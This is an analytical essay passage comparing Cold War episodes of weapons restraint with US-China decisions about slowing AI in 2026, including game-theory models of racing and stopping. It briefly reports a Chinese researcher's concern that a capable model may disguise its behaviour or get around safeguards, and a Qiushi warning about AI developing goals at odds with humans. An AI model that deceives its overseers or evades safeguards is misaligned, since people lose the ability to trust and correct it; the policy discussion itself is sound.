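At the end of March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. The announcement put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. That summer, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and designed a network to detect secret tests, which would have needed 160 to 170 control posts on land and ten ships, according to the National Academies. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The moratorium began on 31 October 1958 and lasted more than a year, although the Soviet Union set off two last explosions in the first days of November. No treaty required the moratorium and nobody built the network, so each side had to rely on its own instruments.

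Many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would cheat. Teller had opposed a halt because there was no sure way to detect small or underground explosions. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had opposed the hydrogen bomb, led a presidential study that found detection technically feasible, according to Time's *The Atom*. By 1960 some people were especially worried about the neutron bomb, a proposed weapon that would kill soldiers mainly by radiation. The physicist Freeman Dyson warned that if a country stopped developing nuclear weapons without being certain that its adversaries had stopped too, it might end up like the Polish army of 1939, facing tanks with cavalry.

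In the summer of 1961, President Kennedy asked the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing, chaired by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, to examine the technical case for new tests. Its members included Bethe and the director of Los Alamos. The panel reported in July that it did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested in secret. American intelligence had noticed suspicious activity, but work unrelated to testing could explain it equally well, so it should not have changed anyone's estimate. The lack of clearer evidence was not reassuring either, because the Soviet Union could have tested underground without leaving any sign.

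The panel was more confident about what would follow from testing or holding back.

| Who tests | What the panel expected |
|---|---|
| Neither country | The United States keeps some of its technical lead for some time |
| Only the Soviet Union, in secret | The Soviet Union could take the lead after three or four years of extensive testing |
| Both countries | Both reach about the same level fairly soon |

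If the Soviet Union was cheating, the United States would lose its lead, but not quickly. Even on the most optimistic estimate, the United States could not have a neutron bomb ready before 1965, and delaying tests by another year or two would hardly change that date. The panel found no proposed test so urgent that a reasonable delay would matter. It also complained that some press statements in the debate were highly misleading and gave the Soviet Union a great deal of information about American programmes.

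Khrushchev resumed testing before Kennedy did. That July he told his weapons scientists that he had decided to end the moratorium. Sakharov argued in a note to him that new tests would mainly help the United States, and Khrushchev rebuked Sakharov in front of his colleagues. The Soviet Union announced its decision on 31 August and set off the first explosion the next day. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September.

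American critics of the moratorium had expected the Soviet Union to break it with secret underground tests. The list of Soviet tests that Russia published in the 1990s includes none between early November 1958 and September 1961. Khrushchev prepared in secret while his diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva, but he tested openly, mostly in the atmosphere.

Fear of an American breakthrough in testing does not explain his decision well, because the United States was not testing. The Soviet government blamed French nuclear tests, which had begun in 1960, and Western threats over Berlin, where East Germany had begun building the wall that August. Panofsky's panel had suggested a military reason a month earlier. It expected Soviet missiles to become less secure once a new American system was operating. The system's name is still secret, but it was probably a reconnaissance satellite. Tests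 would help the Soviet Union develop smaller warheads for mobile missiles.

The moratorium also preserved an American lead, so it was worth less to the Soviet Union than to the United States. Khrushchev was opportunistic in breaking it while the United States was still keeping it, but he was also partly trying to make a vulnerable Soviet force safer. A state that is behind can fear its rival and also not want to keep an agreement that leaves it behind.

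In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect and had caused most of the suspicion.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and the government destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain had proposed a treaty to ban such weapons worldwide. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty at first but changed its position in 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspection from the British draft, and countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

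At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. A few months later, it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which would forbid the programme it was already enlarging. The expansion came before the convention, so loss of faith in a working agreement cannot explain it.

The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian cover. Its scientists used new genetic engineering techniques to make germs deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics. Several factories were kept ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if the government expected a major war with the United States.

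Many people in the programme heard that the United States was doing the same. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed former scientists from the programme's secret laboratories. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that all of them had been required to attend KGB briefings on continuing American work on biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials who distrusted Nixon's announcement could suppose that the United States had closed its military laboratories for show and moved the work to universities and companies.

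Mirror-imaging may have strengthened this suspicion. In 1970 an American army journal published an article about possible weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. Such an article in a Soviet journal would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably read the American one the same way.

American intelligence had also encouraged the belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead the Soviet Union about American research on chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they sent messages through a double agent claiming that the United States still had a secret offensive biological programme. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff drew attention to the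 operation in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) and asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. The title refers to Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who spied for the United States and helped pass on the false information.

The deception could have influenced the Soviet decision, since the messages stopped only months before the leadership approved the expansion. In their 2012 history of the programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake". The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises the book, says that the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviet Union already held. In 2014, Leitenberg told Congress that he had concluded from his interviews that the deception did not affect the decision.

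The Central Committee documents that researchers have obtained never mention the deception. But they date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. Russia still keeps the records of that decision secret.

Soviet leaders had plenty of time to correct any false belief they held in 1971. Leitenberg thinks it is clear that Soviet intelligence never found a place where the supposed American programme could be. If Soviet analysts had seen a 50% chance in 1972 that a secret programme existed, and a 10% chance each year of finding it if it did, then 20 years of finding nothing should have lowered their estimate to about 11%. The Soviet programme continued throughout that time.

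Zilinskas attributes much of the expansion to two men who had other reasons to want it. One of them, Yuri Ovchinnikov, was a biochemist and one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. Soviet biology was far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose followers suppressed genetics until 1964. Ovchinnikov probably decided that only a weapons programme would attract enough money to catch up. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one new weapon.

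General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing biological weapons programme, had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Reports that the United States was using genetic engineering to make weapons were useful to both men, and few people had the clearance to question those reports. This reconstruction relies heavily on inference, because the scientists Zilinskas interviewed lacked the clearance to know about high-level decisions, and the defector who described Ovchinnikov's memorandum to the leadership had never read it.

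The General Staff also had reasons to agree. It thought the United States was ahead in strategic weapons, and Soviet troops had fought Chinese troops on the border in 1969. Zilinskas thinks biological weapons appealed to the General Staff because the Soviet Union's enemies would not know about them and so could not prepare a defence.

A purely defensive motive is hard to reconcile with this secrecy, since a weapon cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. A government that feared American cheating also had good reason to want inspections, although it would then have had to open its own laboratories. The delivery systems the Soviet military built could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg concludes that the targets would have been in Europe and China. Mikhail Gorbachev, who reached major arms control agreements with the West, did not shut the programme down.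 After a defector revealed it in October 1989, he repeatedly denied to American and British leaders that it existed.

### The Soviet answer to the American missile defence plan

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites and 200 interceptors each. In 1974 they reduced this to one site and 100 interceptors each, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System*. Each country had accepted that it could not protect itself from the other's missiles, which removed one reason to keep building more of them. In March 1983, President Reagan announced a research programme aimed at making such protection possible, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative, also known as Star Wars.

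Soviet leaders worried mainly that the Strategic Defense Initiative would weaken their retaliation after an American first strike. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* traces their response mostly through the papers of Vitalii Kataev (also spelled Katayev), a Communist Party defence adviser.

A Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov studied lasers and other beam weapons, which were central to the American plan. It concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers had tried in the 1970s to build lasers for missile defence, but gave up in 1978 after failing to make one powerful enough to destroy a warhead.

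Despite this scepticism, the Soviet defence industry used the American plan to promote its own projects. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes, one for defences on the ground and the other mainly for weapons in space. Many of the projects already existed, and including them in a response to Star Wars probably made their funding more reliable. The leadership did not commit to deploying any of them, but it wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed a large missile defence of its own.

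One of the projects was Skif, a spacecraft that was meant to eventually attack satellites with a laser. In 1985 the government ordered the industry to launch a version the following year, even though it would be little more than a mock-up. By early 1987 arms control had become more important, and officials cancelled the onboard experiments that might have looked like weapons tests. The spacecraft took off that May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error, and work on the next one had stopped by September.

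By then, the leadership had turned to cheaper ways of defeating an American defence. In October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and failed to agree on limits to Star Wars. Two days later, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on countermeasures. The proposals included:

- engines that burned for a shorter time, which would leave the defence less time to hit a rising missile
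- missiles that rotated, so that a laser could not keep heating one spot
- decoys and manoeuvring warheads
- missiles that split into as many as ten separate targets early in their flight
- weapons to destroy the satellites that the defence would need.

Most of these ideas used proven technology and were relatively inexpensive. The Soviet Union kept the changes to its missiles as contingency plans in case arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. A few projects went further, including a gliding warhead that engineers tested twice in 1990 and an improved anti-satellite system that the military put into service in 1991.

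Podvig argues that having these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to reduce their nuclear forces without first stopping Star Wars. By the end of 1987, they had effectively dropped the issue. In the payoff tables, countermeasures raised S, because they reduced the harm an American defence would do to a Soviet Union that had not built one. Velikhov's estimate also meant the Soviet Union could wait to see what the United States deployed. Podvig finds no evidence that the response added much to military spending, although some writers credit Star Wars with exhausting the Soviet economy.

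The Soviet Union did violate the ABM Treaty, but for a different reason. The treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country and face outwards, because a radar in the interior might also guide interceptors. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), drawing on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, reports that the defence minister and the General Staff preferred this site largely because it was cheaper. A permitted site near Norilsk, in the far north, had harsh weather and no infrastructure. The government said the radar was for tracking objects in space. American intelligence discovered the radar in mid-1983, when construction was well advanced, so the Soviet Union must have chosen the site before Reagan's speech.

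American hardliners saw the radar as evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war. Soviet officials knew that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inwards, as Katayev (1986) acknowledged in an internal note. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze promised in September 1989 to dismantle it, and the next month he admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

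The United States protested for years but stayed in the treaty until 2002. Withdrawing over the radar in the 1980s would have freed the Soviet Union to build the large missile defences its industry was proposing.

### When restraint broke

| | Restraint | Belief about the rival | What was true | Decision | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50** | Proposed renunciation | The Soviet Union would build one in time | Soviet research had begun in 1948, and a comparable test came in 1955 | The United States built it | Fear |
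| **Test moratorium, 1958–61** | Parallel halt without a treaty | The Soviet Union might be testing secretly and get a neutron bomb | No known secret tests, and a neutron bomb was years away | The United States held back until the Soviet Union resumed openly | Soviet wish to catch up, and the Berlin crisis |
| **Soviet biological weapons, from 1971** | Convention signed in 1972 | The United States had kept a secret programme | The United States had stopped | The Soviet Union expanded its programme secretly | Military advantage and scientists' ambitions, with fear as an argument |
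| **Missile defence, 1983–87** | ABM Treaty of 1972 | An American defence could make a first strike possible | The main technologies were far from ready | The Soviet Union prepared countermeasures and stayed in the treaty, apart from one radar | Fear, which the countermeasures reduced |

Only the hydrogen bomb decision looks mainly like defensive defection, and it is also the one where the fear was most accurate. An accurate picture of a rival therefore does not guarantee restraint. Truman knew less about Soviet research than historians do now, but better intelligence would have strengthened the case for building the bomb.

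Restraint lasted longer when leaders thought they could still respond after a rival succeeded. Kennedy heard that a delay of a year or two would do little harm, and Soviet leaders heard that American beam weapons were more than a decade away. Truman's scientists told him that atomic bombs would be an adequate reply to a Soviet hydrogen bomb, but the Joint Chiefs disagreed and he sided with them.

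The biological weapons case does not fit this pattern. The Soviet Union could already answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, but it abandoned restraint anyway. The risk was small because laboratories are easy to hide and the convention did not provide for inspections. A hydrogen bomb or a large missile defence would have been much harder to hide because it needed tests that the other side could probably detect.

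In all four cases, people who wanted to develop a weapon cited the rival's supposed progress to argue for it. Kennedy and the Soviet leaders of the 1980s also received sceptical advice from scientists who understood the technology. In the Soviet biological programme, the most influential scientists were asking for the weapons, and secrecy kept most potential critics from hearing about the plan. Truman pursued the hydrogen bomb despite expert advice against it, so such advice is not always enough to preserve restraint.

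Khrushchev's decision suggests that restraint is also weaker when it favours one side. The moratorium left the United States ahead, so the Soviet Union would have had a reason to resume testing even with proof that the United States was not testing.

Four cases chosen because they are well known cannot show how often fear ends restraint. Few historians study decisions to do nothing about a feared weapon, just as few study correct forecasts that a country would not build a bomb.

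## Whether the United States and China fear each other's AI breakthrough

The United States and China have no agreement to slow the development of AI, so fear of a rival's breakthrough matters as a reason never to start holding back. American officials were in roughly the same position in 1949, when they had to choose whether to build a hydrogen bomb or renounce it. In the autumn of 2026, the American and Chinese governments faced the choice of whether to hold back on AI, as the head of a leading American AI company proposed a slowdown and the two countries' presidents met twice.

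### What the two governments have agreed

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI, but said democratic countries should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported the reaction. President Trump said on 13 September that the United States was ahead of China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepted that AI needed some guardrails, but said Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety and that losing the American edge would threaten national security. The next day Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and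 vicious competition".

Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House on 24 September. Trump had written that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi sounded more open to limits, saying that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Officials from the two countries were already discussing guardrails in private (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026), and the presidents agreed to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

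Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. That day Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States would resist rules that stifled AI, as IANS reported in *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). A day later he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little.

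Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the United States and China agreed not to launch any major military operation without a human being involved. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. The understanding limits how the two countries use AI but leaves them free to develop it, so either could honour it and still build a superintelligence.

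### The argument that slowing down would hand China the lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out much of the American case in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that China could compete for it once its leaders understood what AGI meant. He also wanted a long lead for safety, because a country well ahead can give up some of its lead to work carefully. Amodei's condition follows similar reasoning. By June 2025 the fear was familiar enough that Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2025) stated flatly that a decisive Chinese advantage would end American economic and military dominance.

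The officials who rejected a slowdown in 2026 gave reasons that fit different motives. Johnson's warning about national security comes closest to defensive defection. Trump's remark that whoever wins in AI "wins" fits a wish for advantage at least as well as it fits fear, since a president who wants to stay ahead has reason to refuse a slowdown even if he is certain China would join it. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. He was expressing fear of Chinese systems that already exist rather than of a coming breakthrough.

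Trump's vocabulary is a poor guide to what he expects. In September he adopted the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the White House said that Xi had agreed to it. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the change and attached importance to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). A foreign intelligence officer who counted American references to superintelligence, much as RYAN's officers counted lit windows, would have recorded an alarming rise that month, mostly because of the new name.

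Decisions about computer chips are better evidence, because the government gives something up by making them. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, one tier below the company's best. Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* replied that such objections depended on superintelligence being near. The commentary also claimed that AI progress had levelled off. The results of 2026 have refuted that claim, but the point about the objections still holds. An administration that expected China to make a decisive breakthrough within months would be unlikely to sell it better chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise takes the sales as a sign that the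 United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on chips, including chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, but the H200 stayed on sale. The new limits suggest more concern about China's progress, but they also followed a scandal over alleged spying at the top of Nvidia, so they are weak evidence that officials had changed their minds about how near a breakthrough was.

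Someone who shares the fear doesn't have to oppose every safety measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race too little to matter, and might even help the United States. Trump and Johnson's argument is much stronger against a long pause than against requiring models to be tested before release.

### How Beijing sees a slowdown

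Chinese commentators objected above all to Amodei's condition. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Chen that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, complained of countries trying to contain their competitors. The complaint has some force, because if democratic countries slow down only while they stay ahead, China has to accept second place for as long as the arrangement lasts. Khrushchev ended the nuclear test moratorium when it was preserving an American lead, and China would have a similar reason to refuse a slowdown on these terms even if it did not fear American AI. Global Times tends to quote people who support the official line, so these remarks are good evidence of Beijing's public position but weaker evidence of what its leaders believe.

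Fear of falling behind is clearest in the military press. In China Military Online's *Striving to Be First on the Intelligent Track* (2026), Zhang Xicheng compares preparing for AI-enabled war to a quiz in which contestants race to press the buzzer, and warns that even a slightly slow force will struggle to catch up. But he has drones, sensors and quantum technology in mind, and he spends most of the article urging officers to drop old habits, link their systems together and train realistically, much as an American officer might in an article about China.

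Other Chinese writers fear AI itself. Fan Yaolin, a researcher at a centre under China's industry ministry, argues that a general AI which nobody can trace or restrain would only make the risks widespread. In *What Kind of Artificial General Intelligence Do We Need?* (2026), he doubts that developers can build general AI first and add safeguards later, because a capable model may disguise its behaviour or find ways around the safeguards.

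On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a similar warning about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI would rapidly improve itself. It said AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article may express only the journal's own view, and it does not call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also take "intelligence explosion" more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence.

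In the RAND model, fear of AI itself favours restraint because it raises c, the damage from a disaster that both countries would share, while fear of the other country's AI favours racing because it raises the value of arriving first. An American official who read *Qiushi* as proof that China believes in an intelligence explosion, and is therefore racing towards one, would have confused these two fears.

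Chinese leaders may also fear AI for domestic reasons. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. Leaders who worry about losing control at home have a reason to be cautious regardless of what the United States does.

Washington shows less fear of AI itself. Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", though IANS also quotes him as saying that its "bad elements" need to be managed. Rendall and colleagues find that his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share its makers' aims.

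### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In October, Rendall and colleagues judged it far from clear that the two countries were racing. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and they do not think China is obviously talking or acting in public as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, who concludes that people linked to the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing for lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues think some of these people believe the story and others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have a commercial interest in alarm.

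China's public statements prove little, because a government with a secret programme would make the same ones. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while expanding the weapons programme that the treaty banned. China's chip purchases are harder to fake. Bessent said in November that Chinese customers had ordered few H200s, because China was trying to build its own chip industry. A government that expected the race to end within a year or two would want every chip it could get. Passing up good foreign chips makes more sense for a country that expects a long contest and fears that its supplier will cut it off. But Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy, so he had reason to play down Chinese demand.

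The best evidence of Chinese ambition comes from universities and companies. According to Guangming Online's *Unswervingly Exploring China's Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, calls AGI the commanding height of future industry. He admits that China still trails the leaders and wants the state to support bolder research. jacquesthibs reports that the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improving AI a very plain idea. If self-improvement worked well, it could produce the sudden power shift that is most dangerous in Powell's model.

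jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. That would make their goal mainly commercial, since AI that does most mental work would be hugely profitable without making its owner invincible. An American analyst might still find it hard to relax, because the same researchers and data centres could serve either goal. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

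### How far behind China is

A government cannot judge what it would lose by slowing down without knowing the size of its lead. Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, tells Chinese readers that the gap with the United States keeps narrowing. The essay cites test results for three Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bessent prefers to measure the gap by the chips that China can make for itself.

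| Measure | Where China stands | Who cites it |
|---|---|---|
| **General tests** | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models | Zhou |
| **Software engineering** | DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored close to the best closed models | Zhou |
| **Finding security flaws in code** | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Zhou |
| **Chips** | "Probably many years behind" | Bessent |

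These claims can all be right, because a company can lead on one test while trailing on most others, and a comparison may leave out the newest models. The result on security flaws, for example, does not cover GPT-6 Astra. According to Chen, OpenAI said on 1 September that this model had reached its critical threshold for cybersecurity. Bessent's estimate concerns what China can manufacture, but Chinese companies can also use foreign chips or train their models more efficiently. A writer can therefore choose a measure to suit an argument. Tang, who wants more state support for research, stresses that China is still behind. None of the rankings measures how many months China would need to catch up.

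Public tests also leave out systems that companies have built but not released. Suppose American models lead by three months on public tests. If American companies use each new model internally for four months before releasing it, while Chinese companies release theirs at once, the true gap is seven months. If both wait four months, the gap is three months. If only the Chinese companies wait, China is a month ahead. Analysts in Washington and Beijing could therefore agree on every public test score and still disagree about which country is ahead.

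The true size of the gap matters for Amodei's proposal. Suppose the United States wants to keep a lead of at least two months, and American companies work at half speed while Chinese companies continue as before. The lead would then shrink by half a month every month. A three-month lead would allow only two months of slower work, while a seven-month lead would allow ten.

### What outsiders cannot see

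Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and they consider current measures of what it can do imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore study the same models and disagree about which country was stronger. Either government might also have suffered a cyberattack without noticing it. In a crisis, both could then believe they had a good chance of winning a war.

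The pace of progress is also hard to see from outside. Rendall and colleagues think that AI may already be starting to speed up its own development, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering. Any such speedup would happen inside the companies, and it would make each month of lag represent more progress. If progress doubled in speed, a three-month lag would represent as much progress as a six-month lag did at the old pace.

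An analyst without inside access can count chips and measure data centres, but hardware is only part of what makes a model capable. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build a superintelligence on widely available hardware.

Suppose China can use only a sixth as much computing as the United States to train a model. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every year, China could match today's best American model in a little over two and a half years. If they cut it to a sixth every year, it would need only one year. American officials could not tell which rate was right from China's shortage of chips alone, and satellites cannot detect better algorithms.

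American analysts can assess their rival's progress slightly more easily, because they can download China's best open-weight models and study them directly, while Chinese analysts can only send questions to the best American ones. Neither can see what the other country's companies have not released.

### Which beliefs each government holds

Fear justifies racing only if a government holds all three of the beliefs below.

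| Belief | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **The rival's breakthrough is near** | Doubtful, since it still sells China advanced chips | Little public sign of it |
| **The rival would use it to do harm** | Yes, and officials often say so | Yes, but mostly in the form of economic containment |
| **Refusing to slow down helps** | Yes, in both words and policy | Yes for industry and military AI, unknown for superintelligence |

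The evidence is strongest for the American refusal to slow down, because Trump, Johnson and Bessent all publicly defended the country's lead and the government has acted to protect it. It is also fairly clear that American officials expect harm from a Chinese lead, though they speak in general terms of cyberattacks and national security and seldom explain how China would impose its will. They have shown little sign of believing that China is about to overtake them, and Bessent's remark about Chinese chips suggests that he does not believe it.

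The evidence is thinner for China. Beijing has complained for years about American export controls, so its belief that the United States would use a lead to hold it back is probably sincere. The published record does not show that Xi expects an American superintelligence soon, or that he has ordered a programme to build one first. The record would probably look the same if he had ordered one in secret. Historians needed decades and several defectors to learn what Soviet leaders thought during RYAN.

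Both governments therefore appear to be competing mainly for a lasting advantage, and to a lesser extent out of fear of what the other would do with one. The belief that a breakthrough is near could change faster than the others, since a single report might be enough to change it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, partly because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be much more likely if leaders could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

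## Whether information and assurances reduce the fear

A government that breaks restraint because of a false alarm would have kept it if it had known the truth, so accurate information ought to prevent some defections. Suppose officials receive a type of warning that is false five times out of six. They now see a 17% chance that their rival is secretly building a weapon, which is above their tipping belief of 6%, so they are about to build one too. The rival then lets in inspectors who would detect a real programme nine times out of ten. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%, and the government does better to keep restraint.

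Openness helps less when the fear is justified, as it largely was when Truman decided to build the hydrogen bomb. Openness also shows who is ahead, which may be why players in the arms race experiment by Abbink and colleagues attacked more often when they could see each other's rockets. Tan likewise expects that learning a rival is nearly finished will set off a final sprint.

### Learning that a rival has stopped

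*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a dangerous technology at the same speed, each choosing when to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. Each advance by the leader also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk disappears only when both have stopped. The gains from progress may outweigh the danger at first, but eventually the firms reach a point where neither would want to continue if the other stopped.

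If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where a firm left alone in the race would gain nothing by carrying on. Either firm can safely stop there first, because it knows the other would then stop too.

A firm loses more by stopping first when the news is delayed, because until the news arrives it falls behind its rival and still faces the risk of disaster. If the delay is long enough, racing forever, which makes disaster certain, becomes an equilibrium. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, with the unit of time taken as a year, this can happen when the news takes more than 15 years on average. The threshold is this high because an endless race in the example leads to disaster within a year on average. With shorter delays the firms always stop eventually, but each hopes the other will stop first, so they may stop only after passing the safe point.

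So far each firm has known that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival might be a type that never stops, much like the aggressors in Baliga and Sjöström's model. What happens depends on trust, meaning the probability each firm gives to its rival being rational. With an average delay of two years, their formulas give three zones:

- **Below about 9%**, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
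- **Between about 9% and 17%**, there are two possible outcomes. Rational firms stop if they expect each other to stop at an agreed time, but if they expect a race, neither is willing to stop first.
- **Above about 17%**, stopping first is better than joining an endless race, so such a race becomes less likely as trust grows. If trust is 50%, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 4%.

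### Why faster detection can do harm

When trust is low, quicker news can at first make things worse. The table shows what each course of action is worth, in years of profit at the current rate, to a firm that sees an 8% chance that its rival is rational.

| Average delay | Race forever | Stop now, expecting a rational rival to stop too | Race until the rival has visibly stopped | Stop first, expecting a rational rival to follow |
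|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4 years** | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| **1 year** | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| **3 months** | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 |

With a four-year delay, two rational firms can agree to stop at the same moment. Either could cheat by continuing to race until it had proof that the other had stopped, but it would risk disaster for years, so cheating is worth only 1.42.

With a one-year delay, waiting for proof is less dangerous and becomes worth 1.65, more than the 1.51 from keeping the agreement. Each firm would rather wait for proof, so the agreement collapses. Stopping first is worth 1.07, less than the 1.18 from racing, so both firms race to disaster even though they are better informed than before.

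With a three-month delay, a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to notice and follow soon. This makes stopping first worth more than racing, so early stopping is possible again, with one firm going first. In this example, simultaneous stopping fails once the average delay drops below about two years and four months, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay drops below about seven months. Even at three months, the formula gives only an upper limit of 56% on the chance that two rational firms race forever. If trust is below about 5%, no speed of detection can prevent the race.

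Two governments that distrust each other could therefore harm themselves by improving inspections slightly while still relying on a simultaneous halt. They might do better if one side stopped first and the other could confirm it within months.

In the model, news can be late but is never wrong, so the model cannot show how governments would respond to false alarms like those of RYAN. It also assumes that stopping is permanent, whereas a state can restart a research programme. Fudenberg and Koh expect that the threat to restart could help rivals stop earlier but could also support a race that goes past the safe point.

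### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can speed up, slow down or restart whenever they like. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only when the leading technology gets ahead of it. Firms "pace" when they advance no faster than safety research does. Each is willing to pace partly because it knows the other would race if it cheated.

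Secrecy weakens that threat. If rivals cannot see a firm's new models until their release, the firm can race in secret. Its lead grows the longer its rivals take to react, and by the time they do, they cannot close it.

Suppose that racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 50% a year and lowers its rival's at 45%, that safety research can keep up with half of full speed, and that firms discount future profits at 10% a year. Solving the model with these invented figures gives the longest delay at which pacing is still an equilibrium.

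| Yearly risk of disaster when technology is ahead of safety | Longest delay that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 2% | None, since pacing fails even with no delay |
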